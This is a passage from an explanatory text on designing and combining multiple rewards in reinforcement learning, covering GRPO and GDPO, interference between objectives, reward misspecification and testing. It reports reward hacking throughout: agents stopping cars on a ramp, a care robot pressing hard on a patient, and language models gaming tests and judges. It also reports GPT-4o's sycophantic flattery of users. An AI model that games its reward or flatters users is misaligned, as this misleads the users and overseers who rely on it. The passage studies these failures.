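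Derrick Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022. According to *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025), Xin's team found that trying many fixed weights produces a range of trade-offs, while each specialised optimiser finds only one of them.

Gama and Grassi then tested harder problems. The table shows the average change in performance compared with training a separate network for each task:

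| Problem | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best specialised optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping handwritten digits | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did much worse here, but well-chosen fixed weights came close to the best optimiser. These weights were hard to find. Gama and Grassi took theirs from runs of specialised optimisers, so they still had to run the method they were trying to replace. For the molecules, weights taken from a run with a different learning rate gave results from about −50% to −95%. *AutoScale* (2025) still describes finding good weights efficiently as a major open challenge. In the experiments in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), the best weights changed little with the size of the network, so a designer may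 be able to search with a small network and reuse the weights in a large one.

Part of this applies to reward design. A designer whose agent trains badly on several goals should try a plain weighted sum with properly scaled components before a more complicated optimiser. The robot-arm results are the most relevant, although each task had its own reward and the agent worked on one task at a time. Gama and Grassi did not test reinforcement learning.

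The results don't show that a weighted sum can express what a designer wants. Gama and Grassi suggest that the usual limits of weighted sums may matter less in multi-task learning because a large enough network may do well on every task at once. But a larger network won't let a courier rush through a crowd without endangering anyone. The multi-task researchers could also judge their weights separately, by measuring accuracy on each task and averaging the results. The courier company can measure deliveries and collisions too, but to average them it would first need to know how many deliveries a collision is worth.

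## Training a language model on several rewards at once

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model receives one reward at the end of its answer and developers leave out the discount.

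A program that scores a finished answer has all the component scores at once, so it can apply a threshold or any other rule to them and still produce an ordinary reward. It doesn't need the running totals that made curved rules hard to use with the courier robot. Even so, Yang and colleagues find that developers typically balance goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity and accuracy with fixed weighted sums. They also warn that each added term gives the model something new to exploit.

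### How developers combine rewards

Kimi k1.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2025, learned to reason from a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare the lengths of several answers to the same problem and compute

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer receives a length reward of λ, which falls from 0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives λ if it is negative and 0 otherwise, so it never gets a positive reward for being short. If the answers run to 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, a correct one gets 0.5, 0 or −0.5, while a wrong one gets 0, 0 or −0.5. The team multiplied the length reward by a weight, which the paper doesn't give, and added it to the reward for correctness. They started training without the length reward because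 it could slow down early training, and switched it on later.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses a simpler reward. The prompt specifies how many tokens the model should think for, and the developers subtract a penalty proportional to the difference between the answer's length and that target.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a much larger collection of rewards, used for two models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University that work with images as well as text. Each subject has its own checker, because "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in mathematics but not in a test of reading text from a picture. Other checks give a low reward for misplaced formatting markers, heavy mixing of Chinese and English, or long repetitions. A separate model scores how well an answer follows instructions and how fluently it reads. The developers combined training data from these subjects in set proportions.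 These proportions act as another set of weights, since a subject with more prompts has more influence on the model.

A fault in one of these rewards can harm what the model learns from the others, because they all train the same network. In one experiment, the developers carefully tuned the checker for science and mathematics but left the checkers for some other image questions weak. After about 150 steps, progress in science and mathematics stalled too, and test scores in those subjects dropped sharply. In a pilot run, the model learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the judge marked it correct.

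### From several scores to one training signal

A total reward of 1.5 doesn't tell a learning algorithm whether an answer was good, because some prompts are easier than others. Many algorithms therefore use the *advantage*, which is how much better an answer did than the model's usual answers to the same prompt. Older methods train a second network to estimate the usual result. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) compares several answers with each other instead, which saves memory. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, call it a turning point for training models to reason. With several rewards, it usually works like this:

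1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, typically between 4 and 16.
2. A program scores each answer on every component and adds the weighted scores.
3. The program subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the totals are. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits on how far the model may change at once.

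If every answer in a group gets the same total, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often. In a pilot run for the GLM models, over half of the prompts had success rates above 90% after 200 steps. (Kimi k1.5 also compares answers with their group's average, but with a different algorithm.)

Answers can get the same total for quite different reasons. Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for using the required format:

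| Answer | Correct | Format | Total | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

The totals have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO therefore gives the first three answers the same advantage, although only one of them solves the problem. The training signal contains no information about which point each answer earned.

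The problem comes partly from the weights. If correctness and format are worth 1 point each, a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same reward as a wrong answer in the right format. Making correctness worth 2 points would give the correct answer a higher reward.

Changing the weights cannot fix another loss of information. When a group has only two answers, the better one always gets an advantage of 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, however large the gap between their rewards. An answer that is better on both correctness and format therefore gets the same advantage as one that is better on format alone.

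### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, changes the order of the steps. It first subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately, then adds the weighted results. Finally, it rescales the sums across all the prompts in a batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

In the four-answer example, correctness alone gives advantages of 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Format alone gives −0.87, 0.87, 0.87 and −0.87. Adding them gives the last column of the table (before the batch step), where the correct answer now ranks first. In a group of two, an answer that scores higher on both rewards gets an advantage of 1.41, twice that of an answer that scores higher on one and ties on the other.

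GDPO still gives every answer an advantage of zero when two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards disagree on every answer, because the two sets of advantages cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues give an example of this, in which three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, but they mistakenly write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

GDPO also changes how much each goal counts relative to the others, as other kinds of automatic rescaling do. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the rarer success count for more, so the correct answer comes first in the table, where only one answer in four was correct and two in four had the right format. In a group of 16 with one correct answer and eight in the right format, correctness would count about twice as much as format. The same would be true if 15 of the 16 were correct. If all the style scores lay between 0.50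 and 0.51, GDPO would scale that trivial difference up to the size of a meaningful one.

Supporters of the method worry more about the opposite problem. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, points out that if developers add the rewards first, the component that varies most can dominate the total, whatever the intended weights. This is harmless if the designer chose the weights with the units in mind, but few designers know in advance how much each score will vary.

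Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on small models that had to call software tools. Responses received a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score between −3 and 3. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its format was right 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A model trained with a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation never produced the right format. The correctness score had six times the range of the format score, so GDPO gave format a much larger share of the signal than a plain sum does. Some of the improvement may come from this larger share.

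The mathematics results are more mixed. The models earned one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a competition for American school students, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
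| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, length reward for correct answers only | 55.4% (85.6%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both goals for every model in the table. Across all five sets of problems in the study, the GDPO models kept to the limit more often in every comparison, but they were more accurate in only 10 of 15 and less accurate in four. In the first three rows of the table, both methods left the models less accurate than before, so GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers but did not eliminate it.

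Other teams have also used GDPO, for example in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). But in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick out and explain technical terms on the shopping site JD.com, and report that accuracy and completeness fluctuated and then fell badly late in training under both GRPO and GDPO. They were presenting a rival method, but they tested GDPO on sparse, conflicting feedback from real customers, which Liu and colleagues had not done.

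### When the easy goal wins

Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving a competition problem. In Liu and colleagues' runs with the smallest DeepSeek model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. They also tried giving length a smaller weight, using the 7B model and keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made almost no difference, and the share of overlong answers on AIME clearly rose only at 0.25.

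Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With equal weights, a plain sum gives 1 point to both a short wrong answer and a long correct one, while the conditional rule gives the short wrong answer 0. The conditional rule is not a weighted sum of the two scores, because the value of brevity depends on correctness. It produced the only model that was more accurate on AIME than before (last row of the table). Under this rule, changing the weight on length had a steady, predictable effect.

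Du and colleagues had already built a similar condition into Kimi k1.5 by never rewarding a wrong answer for being short. Two other papers support the idea. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes models perform worse. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared the two rules on a small model and found that rewarding only correct answers for brevity made answers both more accurate and shorter.

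The AIME figures come from a small set of problems, so a gain of two or three points is weak evidence on its own. The agreement between teams strengthens the case for the conditional rule.

### A rising total with a falling component

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied how often training raises the scores for some goals while lowering the scores for others. They define *interference* as a fall in one goal's score from its peak, by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another goal's score improves. They trained three small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and brevity, using a plain weighted sum, eight other published methods and one of their own. Interference lowered accuracy in 19 of the 30 runs, but did not affect clarity or brevity in any of them.

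This measure counts losses from the peak, so a goal's score can show interference and still end well above where it started. With the plain sum, one model's accuracy peaked at 0.50 and finished at 0.36, which was still 0.34 higher than before training. The same model finished at 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone, so combining the goals reduced the gain in accuracy.

Summaries of news articles failed more severely. They shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the article fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Their faithfulness score rose, but a summary that short has little room for a false statement.

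Lu and Jiang explain interference with *covariance*, which is positive if answers with a higher total also tend to score higher on a given goal and negative if they tend to score lower. For a small training step,

change in a goal's average ≈ step size × covariance of that goal with the total

Suppose a model gives carefully worked answers and quick guesses equally often. The careful answers score 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity, and the guesses score 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on each reward, the totals are 1.0 and 1.4, so accuracy has a negative covariance with the total. Training on the total makes guesses more common, and average accuracy falls from 0.65 towards 0.5 as the average total rises from 1.2 towards 1.4.

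The weights cause this result, and a weight above 2.33 on accuracy would reverse it. But goals can interfere with each other even when they don't really conflict. The best answer might be both short and accurate, yet hardly ever appear in a group. Training can then settle on quick guesses before the model learns to write it. Lu and Jiang's mathematical analysis identifies a low probability of the best answer as one reason training may stall, and this might explain why models differ so much. Two models from the Qwen2.5 family accounted for 18 of the 19 cases, while the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base was affected only under the plain weighted sum.

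Covariance only partly explains the experimental results. In a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total reward on 42% of prompts and fell slightly, as the theory predicts. But accuracy in mathematics and coverage in news summaries both fell far below their peaks, even though the covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts for accuracy and about 2% for coverage. The formula describes a single training step, and these losses built up over hundreds of steps.

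The remedy, COVER, monitors the covariance between each goal's score and the training signal. It raises a goal's weight whenever that goal's covariance is below the designer's target, and it never lowers a weight. With the highest target tested for accuracy, final accuracy in mathematics rose from 0.36 to 0.44 and the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

At that setting, the covariance never reached its target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step until accuracy made up 74% of the total weight. In effect, COVER was following a schedule that shifted weight to accuracy, and the designer still had to decide how much brevity to give up. A lower target of 0.15 brought no benefit. COVER also failed to prevent the collapse of the news summaries, and on a larger model only one target reliably helped. When the goals improved together even without COVER, using it did little harm,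 and no goal finished more than 0.02 below its result under the plain sum.

### Training on one group of criteria at a time

Some prompts have no single correct answer to check. Developers can then write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with weights, and have a judge model decide whether an answer meets each one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. (Other judges skip the list and give one overall score.)

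Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, argue that averaging so many judgements weakens the signal. They sort the criteria into groups such as accuracy and completeness. If each group's score has variance σ² and no two groups have a correlation above ρ, the variance of the overall reward is at most

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)Σβ²)

where β is each group's share of the weight. With five equal groups and a correlation of 0.4, the overall variance is at most 52% of σ². An answer that is strong on accuracy and weak on completeness ends up near the middle, so the overall scores lie closer together than the scores for any one group.

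The team had a model write 16 answers to each prompt in HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health prompts with criteria from experts, and measured the variance of the rewards. The overall reward had a variance of 0.10, while the variances for the five groups of criteria ranged from 0.16 for communication quality to 0.20 for following instructions and for awareness of context.

Their alternative trains on one group of criteria at a time and moves to the next group after a set period. Four models of different sizes all finished with higher scores than they did with the combined reward:

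| Model | Combined reward | One group at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

These gains are small but consistent, and each figure is an average over five runs. The explanation is less convincing. Lan and colleagues use GRPO's formula, which divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages would be unchanged if averaging only halved every difference between answers. Smaller differences could still matter if they make the judge's mistakes relatively larger, but the variances alone don't show that.

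The designer still has to choose priorities with this method too. The criteria within each group keep their weights, and the order in which the model trained on the groups affected the results. Lan and colleagues therefore added a search that picks the next group by how well the model performs after training on it. Training on accuracy last, or for longest, is also a judgement about its importance, though a less visible one than a weight.

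### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a combined reward in a widely used chatbot began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

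OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model on several reward signals, which score each response on, for example, whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their weights shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

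Adding a term can do this even if nobody touches the existing weights. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the honest reply wins. With the thumbs added at half weight, it scores 1.0 and the flattering reply scores 1.05. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's account doesn't include its weights.)

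OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but this trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had become a reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the trial over their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

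The incident shows that a large company can miss a bad balance despite several kinds of testing. It doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, describes their effects with words like "may" and "likely", and gives no results for a model trained without the new signal. OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is consistent with the later explanation but isn't independent evidence for it. The incident is also weak evidence against weighted rewards in general, since OpenAI describes combining several signals as its normal method and considered the previous version more balanced.

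OpenAI promised changes to its rewards and to how it decided on releases. It said it would revise how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily, and would adjust training to steer the model away from sycophancy. For release decisions, it planned to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions earlier and give more weight to what expert testers noticed. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the trial results looked good.

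## Testing whether the optimised behaviour is the wanted one

A reward can look right and still produce unwanted behaviour once a system maximises it. Designers usually picture ordinary behaviour when they write a reward, but training favours whatever scores highest, including behaviour that nobody pictured. The reward may omit a goal, measure one by a proxy, or give one the wrong weight.

Researchers study these failures by writing two rewards. They train the agent on a *stand-in reward* (often called a proxy) and use a *true reward*, which represents what the designer wants, only to judge the result. Outside these experiments, designers need a stand-in because they have no formula for the true reward.

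### A goal left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a robot whose reward includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. They assume that more of any attribute is better for the person, but that resources are scarce, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. They also assume that the robot keeps going until its reward is as high as possible.

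Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

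| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the reward and the true value rise together, so early tests look good. After the second row, the true value falls while the reward keeps rising. The last stage adds 0.14 to the reward but lowers the true value by almost 2 points.

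Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible level. Here that level is 0, and the site ends only slightly worse than it began. But they also prove that the loss can grow without limit under two further conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or uses more resources. Some missing attribute must also be able to fall very low.

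A courier robot that divides ten hours a day between making deliveries and checking its brakes can meet both conditions. Suppose the true value is ln(hours delivering) + ln(hours checking), but the reward includes only the first term. Five hours of each gives a true value of 3.22. Cutting the checks from 0.1 hours to 0.01 raises the reward by 0.009 and lowers the true value by 2.3. Each further tenfold cut lowers the true value by another 2.3.

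The argument depends on the goals competing for resources. If the only way to deliver quickly were to drive smoothly, leaving smoothness out of the reward would do no harm.

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything its reward doesn't mention, which works in theory but requires the robot to recognise all those things. Another is to update the reward regularly so that it always covers the attributes where more resources would do the most good. On the website, those are revenue and engagement at the start. Once all four attributes reach 5, more resources would do equal good on any of them, and the designers should stop. Regular updates work only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation,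 so people often plan to renegotiate, and the paper argues that perfect rewards are usually just as unattainable.

### Stand-ins and wrong weights

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine faulty rewards in four simulations. The agents controlled self-driving cars in traffic, set restrictions during a COVID-19 epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the video game Riverraid. Some rewards had the right terms with a wrong weight. Others measured a goal by the wrong quantity, or measured it in only some places. The team trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew:

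| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Kind of fault | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Place | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for illness too small | Weight | No | No |
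| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Quantity | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Quantity | Yes | No |

Only one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five other faults. The sample is small, and any weight will do harm if it is wrong enough, but the pattern suggests checking what each term measures before fine-tuning its weight. (Ignoring political cost could also count as leaving out a goal.)

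The clearest sudden change came from rewarding an agent for average speed when it controlled cars joining a busy highway. With small networks, the cars merged and slowed the other traffic a little. Above a certain network size, the agent stopped its cars on the ramp and left them there. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but average commuting time also rose because the cars on the ramp never arrived. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before any visible signs of infection. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but a real government that did the same might have faced public unrest.

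Training length mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Choosing a stand-in reward that correlates with the true one does not reliably prevent this. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the two rewards were positively correlated across runs, even after training had lowered the true reward.

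Pan and colleagues expected reward gaming to get worse as AI systems improved, but later evidence is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in a coding task, where only language models above a certain size gamed the tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also argues that gaming gets worse with ability, because a simple score gives the same mark to very different behaviours and a capable model finds the ones that are easiest to produce. But *SpecBench* (2026), which checks coding agents' work with hidden tests, found less gaming in stronger models, though some in all of them.

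These results may be compatible. Pan and colleagues' networks had only the reward to guide them, so extra ability could only make them better at raising it. A coding model also reads a description of the task, which a stronger model can interpret better. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model games its reward, either. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one of several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters never learned to do so, even after training on examples of gaming.

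### Why almost any stand-in can be gamed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result needs goals that compete for resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped that assumption and asked when a stand-in is completely safe to optimise. Two rewards are *gameable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

where V₁ and V₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the rewards are *ungameable* ("unhackable" in the paper), and raising one can never lower the other. A tie under one reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

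Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is ungameable, because whenever one set of clean rooms earns more reward than another, it is worth at least as much. A reward that gives points only for the attic is gameable, because cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

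Even the safer reward can favour the worse behaviour if the robot is allowed to act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point under this reward and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic earns 0.5 points on average but has an average true value of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random policies, a stand-in reward can be gamed except in two cases. In the first, either the stand-in or the true reward is constant, which means that it gives every policy the same total. In the second, the two rewards rank every policy identically, so the stand-in is as good as the true reward.

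The reason is that a policy's expected reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, as in Skalse and Abate's theorem about Markov rewards. Each reward therefore has one direction of steepest increase in the space of these frequencies. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. A robot that can randomise can make such a change by slightly adjusting the probabilities of its actions.

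Suppose the right weights for the courier are 0.5 on deliveries and 0.5 on safety, but the designer uses 0.6 and 0.4. A change that adds 1 delivery and reduces safety by 1.2 points lowers the true reward by 0.1 but raises the stand-in by 0.12. Some exchange of this kind is mathematically possible however small the error in the weights, and the reward is gameable if the robot has enough freedom to make it.

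The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose score is within some margin of the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. Both sets leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction.

That result no longer holds for a finite list of policies, such as all those that never randomise. The proof gradually turns the true reward into a different one and stops when two policies tie but none have swapped places in the ranking. The resulting reward differs from the true one only in its ties, so it is ungameable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on a single line, because otherwise all the policies tie at the same moment and the reward becomes constant. A designer would have to know the true reward to construct the new one this way.

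Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts tiny differences, as well as behaviours that training is unlikely to find because they score badly on the stand-in, however good they are by the true reward. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes won't learn to solve climate change. "Gameable" also means only that gaming is possible, and four of the nine rewards Pan and colleagues tested did no harm as networks grew. Since almost every reward is gameable in this sense, it is more useful to check what behaviour training actually produces.

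### High scores for strange behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* looks at this question for rewards written by language models. Its benchmark, BIRD, puts different methods through the same loop of writing rewards, training policies on them and revising the rewards. The study compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, and all but one trained 40 policies per search. REvolve did best in three of the four task groups, and the other methods were hard to tell apart.

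The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- judging rewards by whether the robot completed the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

Later rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because they mainly retuned the weights. On the ten robot-arm tasks, revision didn't bring the rewards closer to the simulators' hand-written *reference rewards*. The distance from a reference reward had almost no correlation with how well the robot did (−0.08), so comparing the two formulas is a poor substitute for watching the robot.

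Two of the researchers then watched 257 clips and rated whether the robot completed its task and whether it did so naturally. For walking and crawling with a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 learned policies scored above 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly. To test whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the learned policies, which shows that the reference rewards themselves had loopholes.

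In a separate set of tasks, where a robot arm cares for a patient, a policy for scratching an itch also scored well. At one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

The only two raters also wrote the study, so their ratings may not reflect what most people would think. They agreed much more on whether a task was complete (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether the movement was natural (0.54). For the humanoid robots, however, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Some designers wouldn't mind an odd walk, but the force on the patient's arm is a fault whatever the designer prefers.

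### A procedure for testing

Some tests need no training. A designer can write a few simple policies and calculate the reward each would receive. For the courier, one script might stay at the depot, another might circle the block, and a third might drop every parcel at the first address. If any of them scores close to a sensible delivery round, the reward has a loophole. The scripts need to be plausible ways to score well without doing the job, because easy comparisons prove little. During development, the BIRD researchers checked whether each new reward gave an expert policy a higher score than a random one, and none of about 600 rewards failed.

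During training, the designer should record the total reward, each of its components, and at least one measure that isn't in the reward. *Countdown-Code* kept the true reward out of training and tracked when the proxy reward diverged from it. A courier company could have someone count near misses on a sample of delivery runs. The extra measure has to be independent of the reward. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic model fell short of this because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the reward.

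People should then compare whole runs, preferably alongside runs of an older policy they trust. Video alone may not be enough. In the BIRD study, raters' judgements of completion matched the benchmark scores well for simple robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for the care tasks (0.36), where success depended on forces that video can't show. An AI judge can't easily replace human raters. On the best policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for people.

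Pan and colleagues tried to automate the comparison with a trusted policy by flagging policies whose action probabilities differed from the trusted policy's. Every method they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

The last step is to test under different conditions. New sites can reveal a component that works only where the designer tuned it. Larger networks and longer training can reveal sudden changes that earlier results gave no sign of. Some tests should also take place outside the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, for almost any error in a simulator, some policies will rank one way in the simulator and the opposite way in reality.

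What goes wrong gives some idea of where to look:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The total rises while one component falls | The weights make that goal too cheap to sacrifice | Recalculate what the weights trade for what |
| Every component rises but people like the runs less | A missing goal or a bad stand-in | Ask the raters what is wrong and measure it |
| A silly script scores as well as a good policy | A loophole | Change the reward before training |
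| Good behaviour at one site, bad at another | A measure that covers too little | Measure the goal everywhere it matters |
| The reward jumps suddenly | A new strategy | Watch runs from before and after the jump |
| A good script scores well but training never finds anything like it | The learning algorithm | Change the algorithm or its settings, not the reward |
| Raters disagree with each other | An unclear aim, or missing information | Agree on the aim and show sensor readings |
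| Gaming returns after a period of good work | Proper solutions earn too little reward | Start with easier tasks |

The last row comes from *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). Small language models went back to gaming sooner when the researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each training step. Easier problems prevented this return to gaming in one model but not in another.

### Optimising less

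If the harm comes from optimising an imperfect reward too far, a designer could optimise it less, either by stopping training early or by keeping the new policy close to an old one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, designers have to limit either the available policies or the optimisation.

There is good evidence that this can work. The website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example would do very well if it stopped at the second row. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern when a program generates several answers and picks the one with the highest stand-in reward. As the number of answers grows, the true reward often rises and then falls, and a less strict selection rule can keep it near its peak.

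Knowing when to stop is difficult because the peak appears only in the true reward. In some of that paper's tests, the true reward fell from the start. In others, it stayed flat or fell at first, then rose suddenly when there were many answers to choose from, so stopping early would have missed the improvement.

Developers of chatbots usually keep the new model close to a *reference policy*, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard formula, in which the model maximises the average of

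reward − β × KL(new policy, reference policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*GARDO* (2025) points out that this protection does not distinguish between two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, so the stand-in reward alone determines which becomes more likely. With β = 1, an answer that scores 2 points higher ends up 7.4 times as likely as the other, even if it is worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly notes that the penalty limits how far a model changes but not in which direction, so it keeps gaming rare only if the reference policy rarely games the reward.

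Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more precise defence. They call a policy's behaviour gaming only if optimising the stand-in makes the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. They then prove that

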